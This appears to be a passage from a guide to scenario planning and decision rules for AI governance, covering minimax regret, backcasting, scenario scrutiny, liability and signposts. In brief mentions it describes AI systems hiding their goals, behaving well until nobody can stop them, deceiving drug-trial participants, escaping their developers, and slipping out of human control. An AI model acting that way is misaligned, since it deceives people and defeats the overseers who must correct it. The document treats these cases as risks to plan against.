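They can also work out how much a forecast could be worth. If they knew which future was coming, they would choose alignment research before a take-off and labour insurance otherwise, which would raise the expected benefit from 5.4 to 7.0. A forecast could therefore add at most 1.6, and only if it arrived before they spent the money.

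### Smallest maximum regret

Regret is the difference between what a programme achieves in a given future and what the best available programme would have achieved there:

Regret = benefit of the best programme in that future − benefit of the chosen programme

Under the minimax regret rule, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, the foundation picks the programme whose largest regret is smallest.

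| | Slow progress | Continued progress | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Labour insurance | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Verification technology | 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Alignment research now ranks first because it is never more than 4 points behind the best choice in any scenario, while labour insurance is 8 points behind in a take-off.

This rule differs from maximin, an older rule for preparing for the worst. Under maximin, the foundation would compare only each programme's lowest score, so alignment research and labour insurance would tie at 1, even though a good choice can achieve far more in a take-off than in the slow future.

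Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but it also ignores them when they are available. The foundation would get the same answer even if the chance of a take-off were one in a thousand. Adding a programme can also change the answer, even if that programme isn't chosen. Suppose the staff add teacher training, which scores 10 in the slow future and 0 in the others. The largest regret for alignment research rises from 4 to 9, while for labour insurance it stays at 8. Teacher training also has a largest regret of 9, so labour insurance now ranks first, although its scores and those of alignment research haven't changed.

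Dividing the budget can reduce the largest regret. If benefits are proportional to spending, putting two-thirds into alignment research and one-third into labour insurance lowers it to about 2.7. But the expected benefit also falls, from 5.4 for labour insurance alone to about 4.5.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) compares eleven rules for choosing between options when people can't agree on the probabilities. It suggests using regret when the planner worries about overspending on something that turns out to be unnecessary, and a pass mark when there is a firm requirement, such as a city never running out of water. It also suggests a more cautious rule when failure would be severe.

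However, a cautious rule can't correct bad scores. If alignment research could prevent human extinction in a take-off, a score of 9 may be much too low. With a score of 90, its expected benefit would be 20.3, and it would easily rank first under both rules. People who argue about which rule to use may actually be disagreeing about how bad the worst future is.

### Ranking backward from an agreement

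Now suppose the foundation starts from a goal, a verified international agreement on AI development. Its staff decide that this has three preconditions. They put the chance of adequate alignment at 0.8. If alignment is adequate, they think there is a 0.5 chance that society will be stable enough for governments to make and keep an agreement. If both of those hold, they see a 0.2 chance of working verification. The chance of reaching the goal is the product:

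Chance of success = 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08

The staff then ask what would happen if a programme added 0.1 to one of these probabilities.

| Precondition improved | New calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate alignment | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.09 |
| Social stability | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.096 |
| Working verification | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.12 |

Verification technology came last on expected benefit but now ranks first, even though alignment research scored higher in all three futures. McPhail and colleagues point out that an option that beats another in every scenario ranks above it under all of their rules. So the foundation could not have put verification first by applying a different one of those rules to its original scores.

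The ranking changed because the staff had scored each programme on its own, while an agreement needs all three preconditions. Inspection equipment is of little use if governments won't sign anything, but extremely valuable if it is the only thing missing. Staff can easily overlook this when they score programmes separately, but those who rank backward can just as easily forget that the agreement has an 88 per cent chance of failing even with the best of the three improvements.

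The second and third probabilities must be conditional on the earlier preconditions, or multiplying them will give the wrong answer. A programme may help with more than one precondition. If better alignment also raised the chance of social stability from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of success would be 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2, or 0.108. Verification would still rank first, but by a much smaller margin.

### Why the weakest precondition wins

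Alignment is adequate in 80 of 100 hypothetical worlds, and 40 of those 80 are also stable enough for an agreement. Only 8 of the 40 have working verification. Verification is all the other 32 lack, so improving it can rescue some of them.

More generally, a small increase in one probability raises the chance of success by that increase times the product of the other probabilities. This product is largest for the precondition with the lowest probability, because it leaves out the smallest number. In this example, the product is 0.1 for alignment, 0.16 for stability and 0.4 for verification. Engineers call this product Birnbaum's measure. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand uses it to show that when a system needs every component to work, the least reliable one matters most.

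The advice reverses when any one of several safeguards would be enough. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and making sure that some people survive and recover. A risk causes extinction only if it gets past all three. If its chances of getting past them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the overall risk is 9 per cent. Taking 0.1 off the first figure reduces the overall risk to 8 per cent, but taking 0.1 off the last reduces it to 4.5 per cent. The foundation would therefore reduce the risk most by strengthening the layer that was already strongest. Before ranking measures, its staff need to ask whether success requires all of them or just one.

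### When to fund something else

Cost is the most obvious reason not to fund the weakest precondition. Adding 0.1 to verification raises the chance of an agreement by 0.04, while the same increase raises it by 0.016 for stability and 0.01 for alignment. If the verification increase costs more than 2.5 times as much as the stability increase, or more than four times as much as the alignment increase, the money is better spent elsewhere.

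A precondition may also be weak because nobody knows how to improve it. If a grant would add only 0.02 to verification but 0.1 to stability, it is better spent on stability, because that would raise the chance of success to 9.6 per cent instead of 8.8.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing percentage changes for this reason. A 10 per cent improvement in any of the three probabilities has the same effect on the product. In their example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe, and there may be little anyone can do to limit the damage at that stage, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies.

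They also expect returns to diminish, because people do the easiest work first. Someone with a large budget should therefore usually spread it across all three layers, while a small budget may run out before another layer becomes a better choice than the best one. The same applies to preconditions. If the chance of working verification reached 0.5, it would no longer be weaker than social stability.

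Finally, the foundation should consider what the work would be worth if there were no agreement:

Value of a programme = increase in the chance of success × value of success + chance of failure × value of the work if the plan fails

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 points. If verification technology is useless without an agreement, adding 0.1 to verification is worth 0.04 × 100, or 4 points. If alignment research would be worth 5 points without an agreement, its total is 0.01 × 100 + 0.91 × 5, or about 5.6 points, so it ranks higher. Verification would tie with it if verification were worth about 1.8 points without an agreement. Ryan Greenblatt's view that verification would help a lot even without the rest of Plan A therefore makes a real difference to where verification should rank.

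### Choosing the risks first

Planners can determine much of a ranking before they write any scenarios, by deciding which harms count. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, openly choose to concentrate on three severe risks: takeover by misaligned AI systems, wars caused by competition over AI, and the use of AI to concentrate power in a small group.

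They describe nine strategic visions, broad views of how the world could safely manage the arrival of powerful AI. They rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on the three risks, then ask which policy objectives would be desirable under it. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all the visions. Increasing America's lead over China is less valuable under visions meant to preserve a balance of power between countries.

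This resembles ranking by a pass mark, where planners count the futures in which a measure is good enough. They don't need probabilities, but the ranking depends on the mark they choose. In the foundation's example, with a pass mark of 1 point, alignment research and labour insurance pass in all three futures and verification passes in two. With a pass mark of 5, each programme passes in only one. Counting also favours a measure that helps a little in each of nine visions over one that is indispensable to a single vision, even if that vision is by far the best.

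Labour insurance would score poorly under the IAPS scheme because unemployment isn't one of the three risks. It could gain points only indirectly, for example if mass unemployment made a vision politically impossible. The use of AI by terrorists to make biological weapons isn't on the list either, although better cybersecurity would help keep dangerous models away from them.

The Centre for Future Generations used a stricter test in *AI Preparedness*, selecting twenty European policy options that each perform well in all five of its AI scenarios. It also assessed how urgent, politically tractable and difficult to carry out each option was. Because the aim was to strengthen Europe's position, the list is organised around competitiveness, digital sovereignty and a leading role in global governance.

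Options that work in every scenario are attractive to a government that can't agree on a forecast. But requiring this rules out measures that are useless in one future and vital in another. The foundation's verification programme, for example, scores 0 if progress is slow and 8 in a take-off. A government that uses a list made this way should set some money aside for such measures.

### Attaching research questions to scenarios

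In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's technical governance team, use scenarios to organise about 400 research questions. They rate four possible responses to advanced AI on the risks they most want to avoid. One of these risks is "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions become permanent, for instance under a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
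|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI work, then stop it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Countries slow each other's progress by threatening to sabotage it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

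They mark about 40 per cent of the projects as especially important and show which scenarios the main questions apply to. The questions that apply to all four scenarios include how to respond to an AI emergency, how to keep algorithms secret, and how much computing power the leading systems will need. Someone who doesn't know which scenario to expect could reasonably start with these.

Other choices are closer to ranking by the weakest precondition. Barnett and Scher give high priority to winning over decision-makers because they consider it the hardest part of building an off switch. They also want a detailed design soon, since others can't do much useful preparation until they know what to build. They label some questions as better suited to governments or AI companies, and others as work for later. These labels help an organisation choose work it can do, which a list ranked only by importance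 would not.

The structure favours work that makes a halt possible, as the authors intend. They call the other three strategies reckless and give Light-Touch and Threat of Sabotage less space. They also leave most questions about what should follow a halt for later. Unemployment isn't among their main risks, and they assume that AI will far surpass human experts by default, so they have no scenario in which progress stalls. They argue that an off switch would also be useful to people who doubt the danger of misalignment, because the same monitoring would help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous technology. If so, some of the work would still be useful even if the main argument for a halt were wrong.

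Their ratings show how dangerous each scenario would be, but not how likely anyone is to achieve it. They list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt but leave it out of the ratings. For the US National Project, they name seven challenges, from keeping ahead of other countries to preventing an authoritarian seizure of power. If the project had an 80 per cent chance of meeting each challenge, given that it had met the earlier ones, it would have only about a 21 per cent chance of meeting all seven. That is a good argument against the project. But a halt also needs many things to go right, including broad agreement, reliable monitoring and enforcement that might have to last for decades, so a fair comparison would multiply the probabilities for both.

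### Ranking by strategic parameters

*AI Clarity* (2024), from Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on existential risk from AI, sets out a plan to collect and generate AI scenarios, then look for the strategies that best reduce existential risk across all the plausible ones. Each scenario combines strategic parameters, which are features of the world that largely determine which measures would work. Examples are how soon transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to align.

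A Convergence Analysis post on the method combines three possible arrival times with three levels of difficulty to make nine scenarios. People can judge a strategy in each of nine scenarios, but adding parameters soon produces too many scenarios to judge. One study of European competition law has five parameters and 486 combinations, and another study has 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations.

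The competition study judged its policy against each parameter separately, which saves a lot of work but can hide important interactions between parameters. For example, a later arrival of AI may seem safer in general, but an earlier one could be better if alignment is easy and AI brings large benefits. The study with 14 parameters surveyed experts and used their forecasts to find four clusters of outcomes. Convergence Analysis notes that these clusters are only as accurate as the experts' forecasts. A danger that few experts expected might not appear in any of the clusters.

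*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) shows how parameters can change a ranking. It compares three strategies at different levels of alignment difficulty and for transformative AI arriving in anywhere from about three years to more than thirty. It favours regulated development with international cooperation when there is plenty of time, especially if alignment is easy. If alignment is easy but transformative AI is less than five years away, it leans towards a race led by the United States and its allies. If alignment is very hard and time is limited, it prefers a global moratorium, because it no longer matters who wins the race.

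Readers can use this analysis to find which strategy their own beliefs favor and which uncertainty would change their minds. But the authors assume that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader starts roughly indifferent between them. When they rank the strategies by feasibility, they put cooperation first and a moratorium last. A moratorium may therefore be the best strategy in a particular scenario and still be a poor choice for a group with almost no chance of bringing it about.

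Convergence Analysis gives priority to existential dangers and to scenarios in which transformative AI arrives within ten years. Labour insurance would therefore matter under its method mainly for any effect on existential risk, such as keeping society stable enough to deal with other threats. Convergence Analysis accepts that reducing existential risk from AI isn't a perfect measure of value, since AI might help people avoid other catastrophes and AI systems might themselves come to matter morally. Similarly, the three strategies that Martin and colleagues compare are not meant to solve every social or economic problem that AI might cause.

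Martin and colleagues also consider how easily a government could change course, which the foundation's formulas all leave out. They think a government that began with cooperation could later tighten its rules into a moratorium, but one that began with a race would struggle to win back other countries' trust. This favours starting with cooperation while the difficulty of alignment is unknown. But the argument depends on having time to switch, and they rule out cooperation on the shortest timelines because the pressure to race would be too strong.

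## Using both methods together and checking the result

The charitable foundation's staff wrote their backcast as if the world of 2035 would be much like that of 2026, apart from the changes they wanted. In it, legislators are willing to act and there are few enough AI companies to inspect. Exploratory scenarios could describe worlds where neither is true, but they wouldn't include plans for what to do there. Planners can produce a plan for each of several different futures by backcasting from the same goal in each one, though this takes much more work.

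### Which method, and in what order

One method is often enough. Exploratory scenarios alone suit people who already have a plan and want to know where it fails, or who can't yet agree on a goal. Backcasting alone suits a group that shares a goal and controls most of what it needs, such as an AI company planning its own safety work. Using both is most useful to a group that has a clear goal but little control over the conditions it will work in. Most charities working on AI policy are in this position.

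The exploratory work should normally come first, so that planners can look for obstacles in each future before they choose their steps. Backcasting once and then testing the resulting actions against several futures takes less work, but planners then miss the actions that only a hostile future would suggest.

Kok and colleagues make an exception for futures that break with most current trends. They found that the most useful settings for a backcast differed from the present in some important ways but not all, and they suggest backcasting directly to the more radical futures. This is a problem for AI safety planners, who worry most about some of the futures that differ most from today. A group could give a take-off in AI capabilities its own, longer workshop instead of treating it as one of four settings.

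### Four futures for Europe's water

Kok and colleagues combined both methods in a project on Europe's fresh water up to 2050. In workshops between 2007 and 2010, officials, scientists, business people and campaigners wrote four exploratory scenarios. In Economy First, markets are global and lightly regulated. In Fortress Europe, crises and terrorism lead the EU to close its borders and aim for self-sufficiency. In Policy Rules, the outcome depends on EU policy, which fails for years before it recovers. In Sustainability Eventually, it depends on a slow shift to local government and greener habits.

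At a three-day workshop in Paris, four groups then backcast from the same goal of managing, supplying and using water sustainably. Each group had to treat its scenario as fixed. It listed the obstacles and opportunities in that scenario, set milestones, and chose actions to reach them. The Economy First group relied on pollution taxes and new technology. The Fortress Europe group presented water as a matter of food supply and security, and proposed an EU Flood Defence Agency.

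The groups produced 243 obstacles, opportunities, milestones and actions, from which the researchers and participants drew 15 "robust elements" that could matter in all four futures. That was more than the researchers had expected. However, the 15 include lack of money, weak governance and the effects of climate change, which are not actions. The team compiled the list in three ways, and only awareness-raising came out of all three. Kok and colleagues conclude that none of the elements was fully robust, because the timing, the source of money or the people responsible differed between futures. For example, every group wanted new technology, but of very different kinds.

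The groups had been precise about when things should happen but much less so about who should do them and how. Participants noticed this vagueness. Of the 13 who filled in a questionnaire, 11 were satisfied with the exploratory scenarios but only 7 with the robust strategies.

The goal also changed from group to group. The Economy First group wanted sustainable water as far as economic interests allowed, and the Fortress Europe group as far as security allowed. Some backcasts contradicted their scenarios. In Sustainability Eventually, a divide grows between countries with plenty of water and those without, but the backcast omits it.

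van Vliet and Kok (2013), in *Combining backcasting and exploratory scenarios to develop robust water strategies*, report on ten smaller versions of the exercise, in places from Estonia to Spain. Participants came up with about 500 actions, which they and the organisers summarised in 130 strategies. They identified 59 robust strategies, between two and 12 in each place, but none was robust in all ten places. Taxes, subsidies and investment programmes came closest, with six.

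The futures did affect the results. Groups working in Fortress Europe found an average of 11.7 obstacles per backcast, compared with 6.8 in Policy Rules. At Lake Peipsi in Estonia, participants could not find a way to reduce phosphorus to their target level. This result is useful because it shows that either the goal was too ambitious or the group lacked knowledge it needed.

But "robust" meant different things in different places. Only three of the ten places wrote backcasts for all four futures, and an action can more easily recur in two futures than in four. Participants in one place worked only with Sustainability Eventually because it was the only future they wanted, though they later discussed whether their strategies would work in the others.

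An action can also recur across futures because the same people like it in each one, or because they describe it so loosely that it fits anything. Somebody has to test it in each future to find out whether it would work. Van Vliet and Kok describe an exercise in which Svenfelt and colleagues tested actions collected by questionnaire in this way. The great majority were usable only in the two futures with heavy government regulation.

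### The same method applied to AI inspection

The foundation could backcast to independent inspection inside four of the 2026 British scenarios. Its notes might look like this:

| Future | Main obstacle | What inspection would need |
|---|---|---|
| Open Frontier | Many developers, and models anyone can download | Cheap automated tests; checks at companies that rent out computing power |
| Augmented Growth | Countries secretly break shared standards | Inspectors who can work across borders; ways to find undeclared systems |
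| Transformation Economy | Two dominant companies can refuse to cooperate | Strong legal powers; large customers who insist on inspection |
| Take-Off | Systems change quickly, and one hides its goals | Access to systems in internal use; tests that detect hidden goals |

Before the staff call an action robust, they should write down who would do it, by when and for what purpose in each future, then check whether it is still the same action. For example, "better tests" could appear in all four rows but refer to different research programmes. Developing cheap tests for thousands of open models is different from developing tests that reveal hidden goals, and a grant for one might do nothing for the other.

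Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* (2026) describes a similarly designed workshop on AI and jobs. In July 2026, the nonprofit and the Windfall Trust brought 46 people from AI companies, trade unions, campaign groups and international organisations to Washington to consider two versions of 2030. In "Slow", AI disrupts work gradually, and in "Fast", jobs disappear more quickly than new ones arrive. Participants worked backward to actions worth starting in 2026 in either case, then voted on them. Because they began with a prepared list of recommendations, the exercise was closer to testing options than to a full backcast.

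Working with both futures changed some of the advice. Participants favoured expanding existing programmes such as Medicare and Social Security partly because a government in the Fast future might not have time to build new ones. Participants in the American discussions generally wanted training in both futures, while those in the global discussions tended to think it mattered mainly in the Slow future.

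Many participants also worried that their proposals would not be enough to handle the disruption in Fast. Looking only for actions that suit both futures could easily lead to this problem, so planners should also list the measures that only the severe future requires and note how early each would have to start.

### Scenario scrutiny

Planners who combine the two methods end up with a list of actions, but they may never have followed any one of them through to its consequences. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project proposed a test for this, which it calls scenario scrutiny. Someone with a policy proposal tries to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The procedure is roughly this:

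1. Describe what you expect to happen without the proposal.
2. Add the proposal and keep asking "what happens next?" until the story reaches an outcome.
3. At each step, ask whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If one isn't, write what it would do instead or explain why it holds back.
4. Change an assumption. Perhaps alignment is harder than you thought, or a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, or China has time to build its own chip industry.

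The team hopes to expose six kinds of weakness:

| Weakness | Example | What the writer discovers |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights | Calling for "democratic, multinational" development of AGI | Nobody has worked out who would do what |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AI can do the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | "Beat China" to AGI | The winner has no plan for using its lead |
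| Optimistic assumptions | A treaty that every country simply keeps | Countries have reasons to look for a way out |
| Inconsistencies | A pause that depends on verification nobody has built | An earlier step is missing |
| Missing what matters | Making AI companies liable for harm | The law doesn't affect the decisive moment |

For a small measure, the team suggests finding a future in which it makes a difference, even if it doesn't save the world. The team then suggests asking how likely that future is and how far the writer had to depart from the expected course of events to reach it. Even a one-page story is better than none. A good story doesn't prove that a policy is good, but it is reasonable to ask for one, just as a client might ask to see a builder's blueprint before awarding a contract.

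A reader objected to the third step, arguing that leaders such as Donald Trump often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that it uses the step as a sanity check and doesn't believe the world is really in equilibrium. A plan may depend on a president acting against his interests if its author gives a reason to expect it. Another reader pointed out that a story can also assume that somebody has the authority to pause a project or enforce a rule. Writers should therefore ask who is allowed to take each action as well as who would want to.

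The team concedes four drawbacks. Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts the author is sure of or which parts the argument depends on. Busy officials can take in a list of principles faster than a story. Writers can become more confident while still confused about the parts they skipped. They may also plan too much for one future, which the team considers perhaps the biggest risk. Its remedies are footnotes, outside reviewers, and several scenarios with different starting points.

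The team also claims that writing a scenario reduces confusion more than abstract argument does, but it offers no experiment to support this. Explaining an event tends to make it seem more likely, so people who write out how their own proposal could succeed may trust it too much. It is therefore safer to use the method to reject or repair proposals rather than to build confidence in them, and to do a premortem on any that pass.

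### Is the liability example fair?

The team uses the crisis in *AI 2027* to show how a policy can miss what matters. In that crisis, OpenBrain has to choose between losing control of Agent-4 and losing the race to its Chinese rival. A liability law might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but it doesn't help with that choice. The team accepts that someone who worries mainly about misuse, or who sees liability as one part of a larger package, could still support such a law. It criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI but recommend liability anyway.

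An advocate of liability would probably say this story brings in the law too late. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that companies change their behaviour because they expect to pay damages, well before any court orders them to. A fair story would start when Congress passed the law and follow OpenBrain's decisions from then on.

Because no company could pay for a global catastrophe, Weil, a law professor, also proposes that courts award extra damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial deceives 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury decides that using the system also carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million. Developers would also need insurance,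 and more of it for systems with more dangerous capabilities. Those that could neither get insurance nor cover the risk themselves could not deploy their systems. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026), Weil defended compulsory insurance as better than letting developers choose their own safety auditors, because insurers would have their own money at stake.

Weil's proposal can go through the same scrutiny. If Congress passed it in 2026, insurers would study OpenBrain's systems and set a price. No insurer can lose more than it owns, so the price would reflect the lawsuits it expects, including those over near misses, but not the risk of human extinction. If a misaligned system behaves well until nobody can stop it, there may be few near misses, which would keep insurance cheap. Weil accepts that liability works badly when near misses are unlikely, though he sees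 no strong reason to think they are.

OpenBrain also runs Agent-4 inside the company. Weil describes the insurance rule as applying when companies deploy dangerous systems, so Congress would have to make clear that the rule covers internal use. Ramakrishnan, another legal scholar, lists internal deployment among the limits on the scope of products liability. The Chinese company also faces no American lawsuits. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries enforce each other's judgments but doubts it is feasible, and he concedes that companies may be unable to protect their systems from hackers working for a foreign state.

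So Weil largely agrees with the AI Futures Project that liability can't end a race between countries. But the example doesn't show that liability would have achieved little in the world of *AI 2027*, because the team never works out how the law would have changed OpenBrain's earlier decisions. A critic can make almost any policy look useless by introducing it at the worst moment. One fair arrangement would be to let the advocate choose when the policy starts and let the critic decide how everyone else responds.

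### Signposts and review dates

Even a plan that passes these tests will need changing. Kok and colleagues mention "signposts", factors people can monitor to see which future the world is moving towards. A useful signpost has to appear early enough to act on. If the foundation needs two years to train more inspectors and a signpost gives only one year's warning, the foundation has to start training before the signpost appears.

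People also have to agree that a signpost has been reached. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique of Plan A, compares nuclear deterrence, in which each side has radar to detect missiles, with a system in which a panel of quarrelsome experts has to agree that someone may have launched them. The signpost "AI systems become dangerous" would depend on that kind of expert agreement. "An AI system copies itself outside its developer's computers" is closer to radar, though someone still has to detect and report it.

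A signpost is much more useful when it is tied to an action. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Anthropic has proposed three levels of response to job losses from AI. Governments would introduce capital accounts and wage insurance now, expand unemployment insurance if joblessness reached the level of a recession, and make payments similar to a universal basic income only if joblessness went far beyond past experience. The plan is clear, but an ordinary recession could trigger the second level, and unemployment figures show job losses only after they have happened.

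At the Partnership on AI workshop, some groups wanted triggers that would expand unemployment insurance automatically. Others replied that governments have historically built such measures only after a crisis. If so, planners should campaign for an automatic trigger and also have a law drafted and ready for a crisis.

Signposts will miss some changes, so a plan also needs fixed review dates. The Government Office for Science replaced its 2023 scenarios in 2026, after large changes in AI capabilities, investment, adoption and world politics. Anyone who relied on the first set in 2025 was already using outdated scenarios. For a plan about AI, a short review every six months and another after any major election or AI incident seems reasonable, though nobody has tested how often is best. Some water planners also give each action a "sell-by date", after which they expect it to stop working, and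 prepare a replacement in advance.

### When a precondition fails

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) is a three-part retrospective on the forum LessWrong about what its author took to be the AI safety community's plan in 2024. The first part describes the plan's three steps. The community would buy time, mainly through companies' promises to pause if tests showed danger. It would then get useful research out of AI systems that were powerful but not too powerful, and finally turn that research into technical and political solutions. People put the least effort into the third step, and many hoped to improvise it.

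The later parts review how the plan's assumptions and investments had fared:

| What the plan relied on or invested in | The author's view in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary promises by companies | Unlikely to hold; most were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had loosened its own |
| Enough time | AI might automate nearly all coding by 2028 |
| Ambitious alignment research | No very large successes |
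| Support from the US government | The administration openly opposed "AI safety" |
| Practical methods for aligning and controlling current systems | Worked on more capable systems than some had expected |
| Anthropic as a leading developer | Competitive with OpenAI despite having less computing power |

*Have we already lost?* concludes that the answer is no. Some readers disputed its account. One thought it described a single group's plan, not the whole field's. Another objected to its claim that the community had lost its independence from Anthropic, since many other safety organisations exist. A plan written down in 2024, with names and dates, would have left less room for dispute over whose plan it was. It could also have set a review for the November 2024 election. The author recalls thinking on election night that AI governance had moved to "hard mode", but published this review 17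 months later.

When a precondition fails, planners should first ask whether they have lost the precondition or only one way of meeting it. Voluntary promises were one way to buy time. The 2024 plan had a less favoured alternative, in which one developer got far enough ahead to spend several months on safety. *Have we already lost?* notes in its third part that Anthropic's success makes this more plausible. But it would bring new dangers, because much would depend on one company's judgement and commercial interests. An alternative therefore needs its own backcast before anyone adopts it.

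Planners then have to check everything that depended on the failed step. With less time, the community would need to turn AI research into solutions sooner, which is the step it had prepared for least. If there is no other way to meet a precondition, the planners can move the date, accept a lesser goal or give up the goal, but they should say openly which they chose.

Good news also needs review, and the escapes of AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic three months later are a reason to revisit the row on practical methods.

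Some work depends less on any one plan succeeding. *The Plan 2023 Version* (2023), a LessWrong post about alignment research, recommends working on "robust bottlenecks", problems that block many different routes. This is the same idea as looking for actions that recur across several backcasts, and it likewise requires checking that the problem is the same on each route.

### A one-page checklist

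A reviewer can check a scenario document for these signs of failure. The questions about goals apply only to normative scenarios, and the questions about a set of futures apply only to exploratory ones.

| Question | Visible sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Is it clear what kind of scenario this is? | You can't tell which parts the author predicts and which the author hopes for |
| Is the goal specific? | Two readers disagree about whether a given world would meet it |
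| Does the set cover the main dangers? | A serious risk from someone else's list would change nothing in any scenario |
| Do dangers appear in more than one future? | Severe misalignment occurs only in the most extreme story |
| Does each action have an owner? | Sentences such as "awareness must increase", with no name or date |
| Are the robust actions really the same action? | One heading covers different people, purposes or technologies in different futures |
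| Do people and governments follow their incentives? | A rival cooperates and the author gives no reason |
| Has the author faced the hardest step? | One sentence introduces a technology nobody has built, with a date counted back from the goal |
| What if the plan fails halfway? | The story covers full success and no attempt at all, with nothing in between |
| Can you see how the author ranked the options? | A list of priorities with no rule, or one that reverses after a small change in the odds |
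| Would anyone notice that the document was out of date? | No signposts, no review date and nobody responsible for either |
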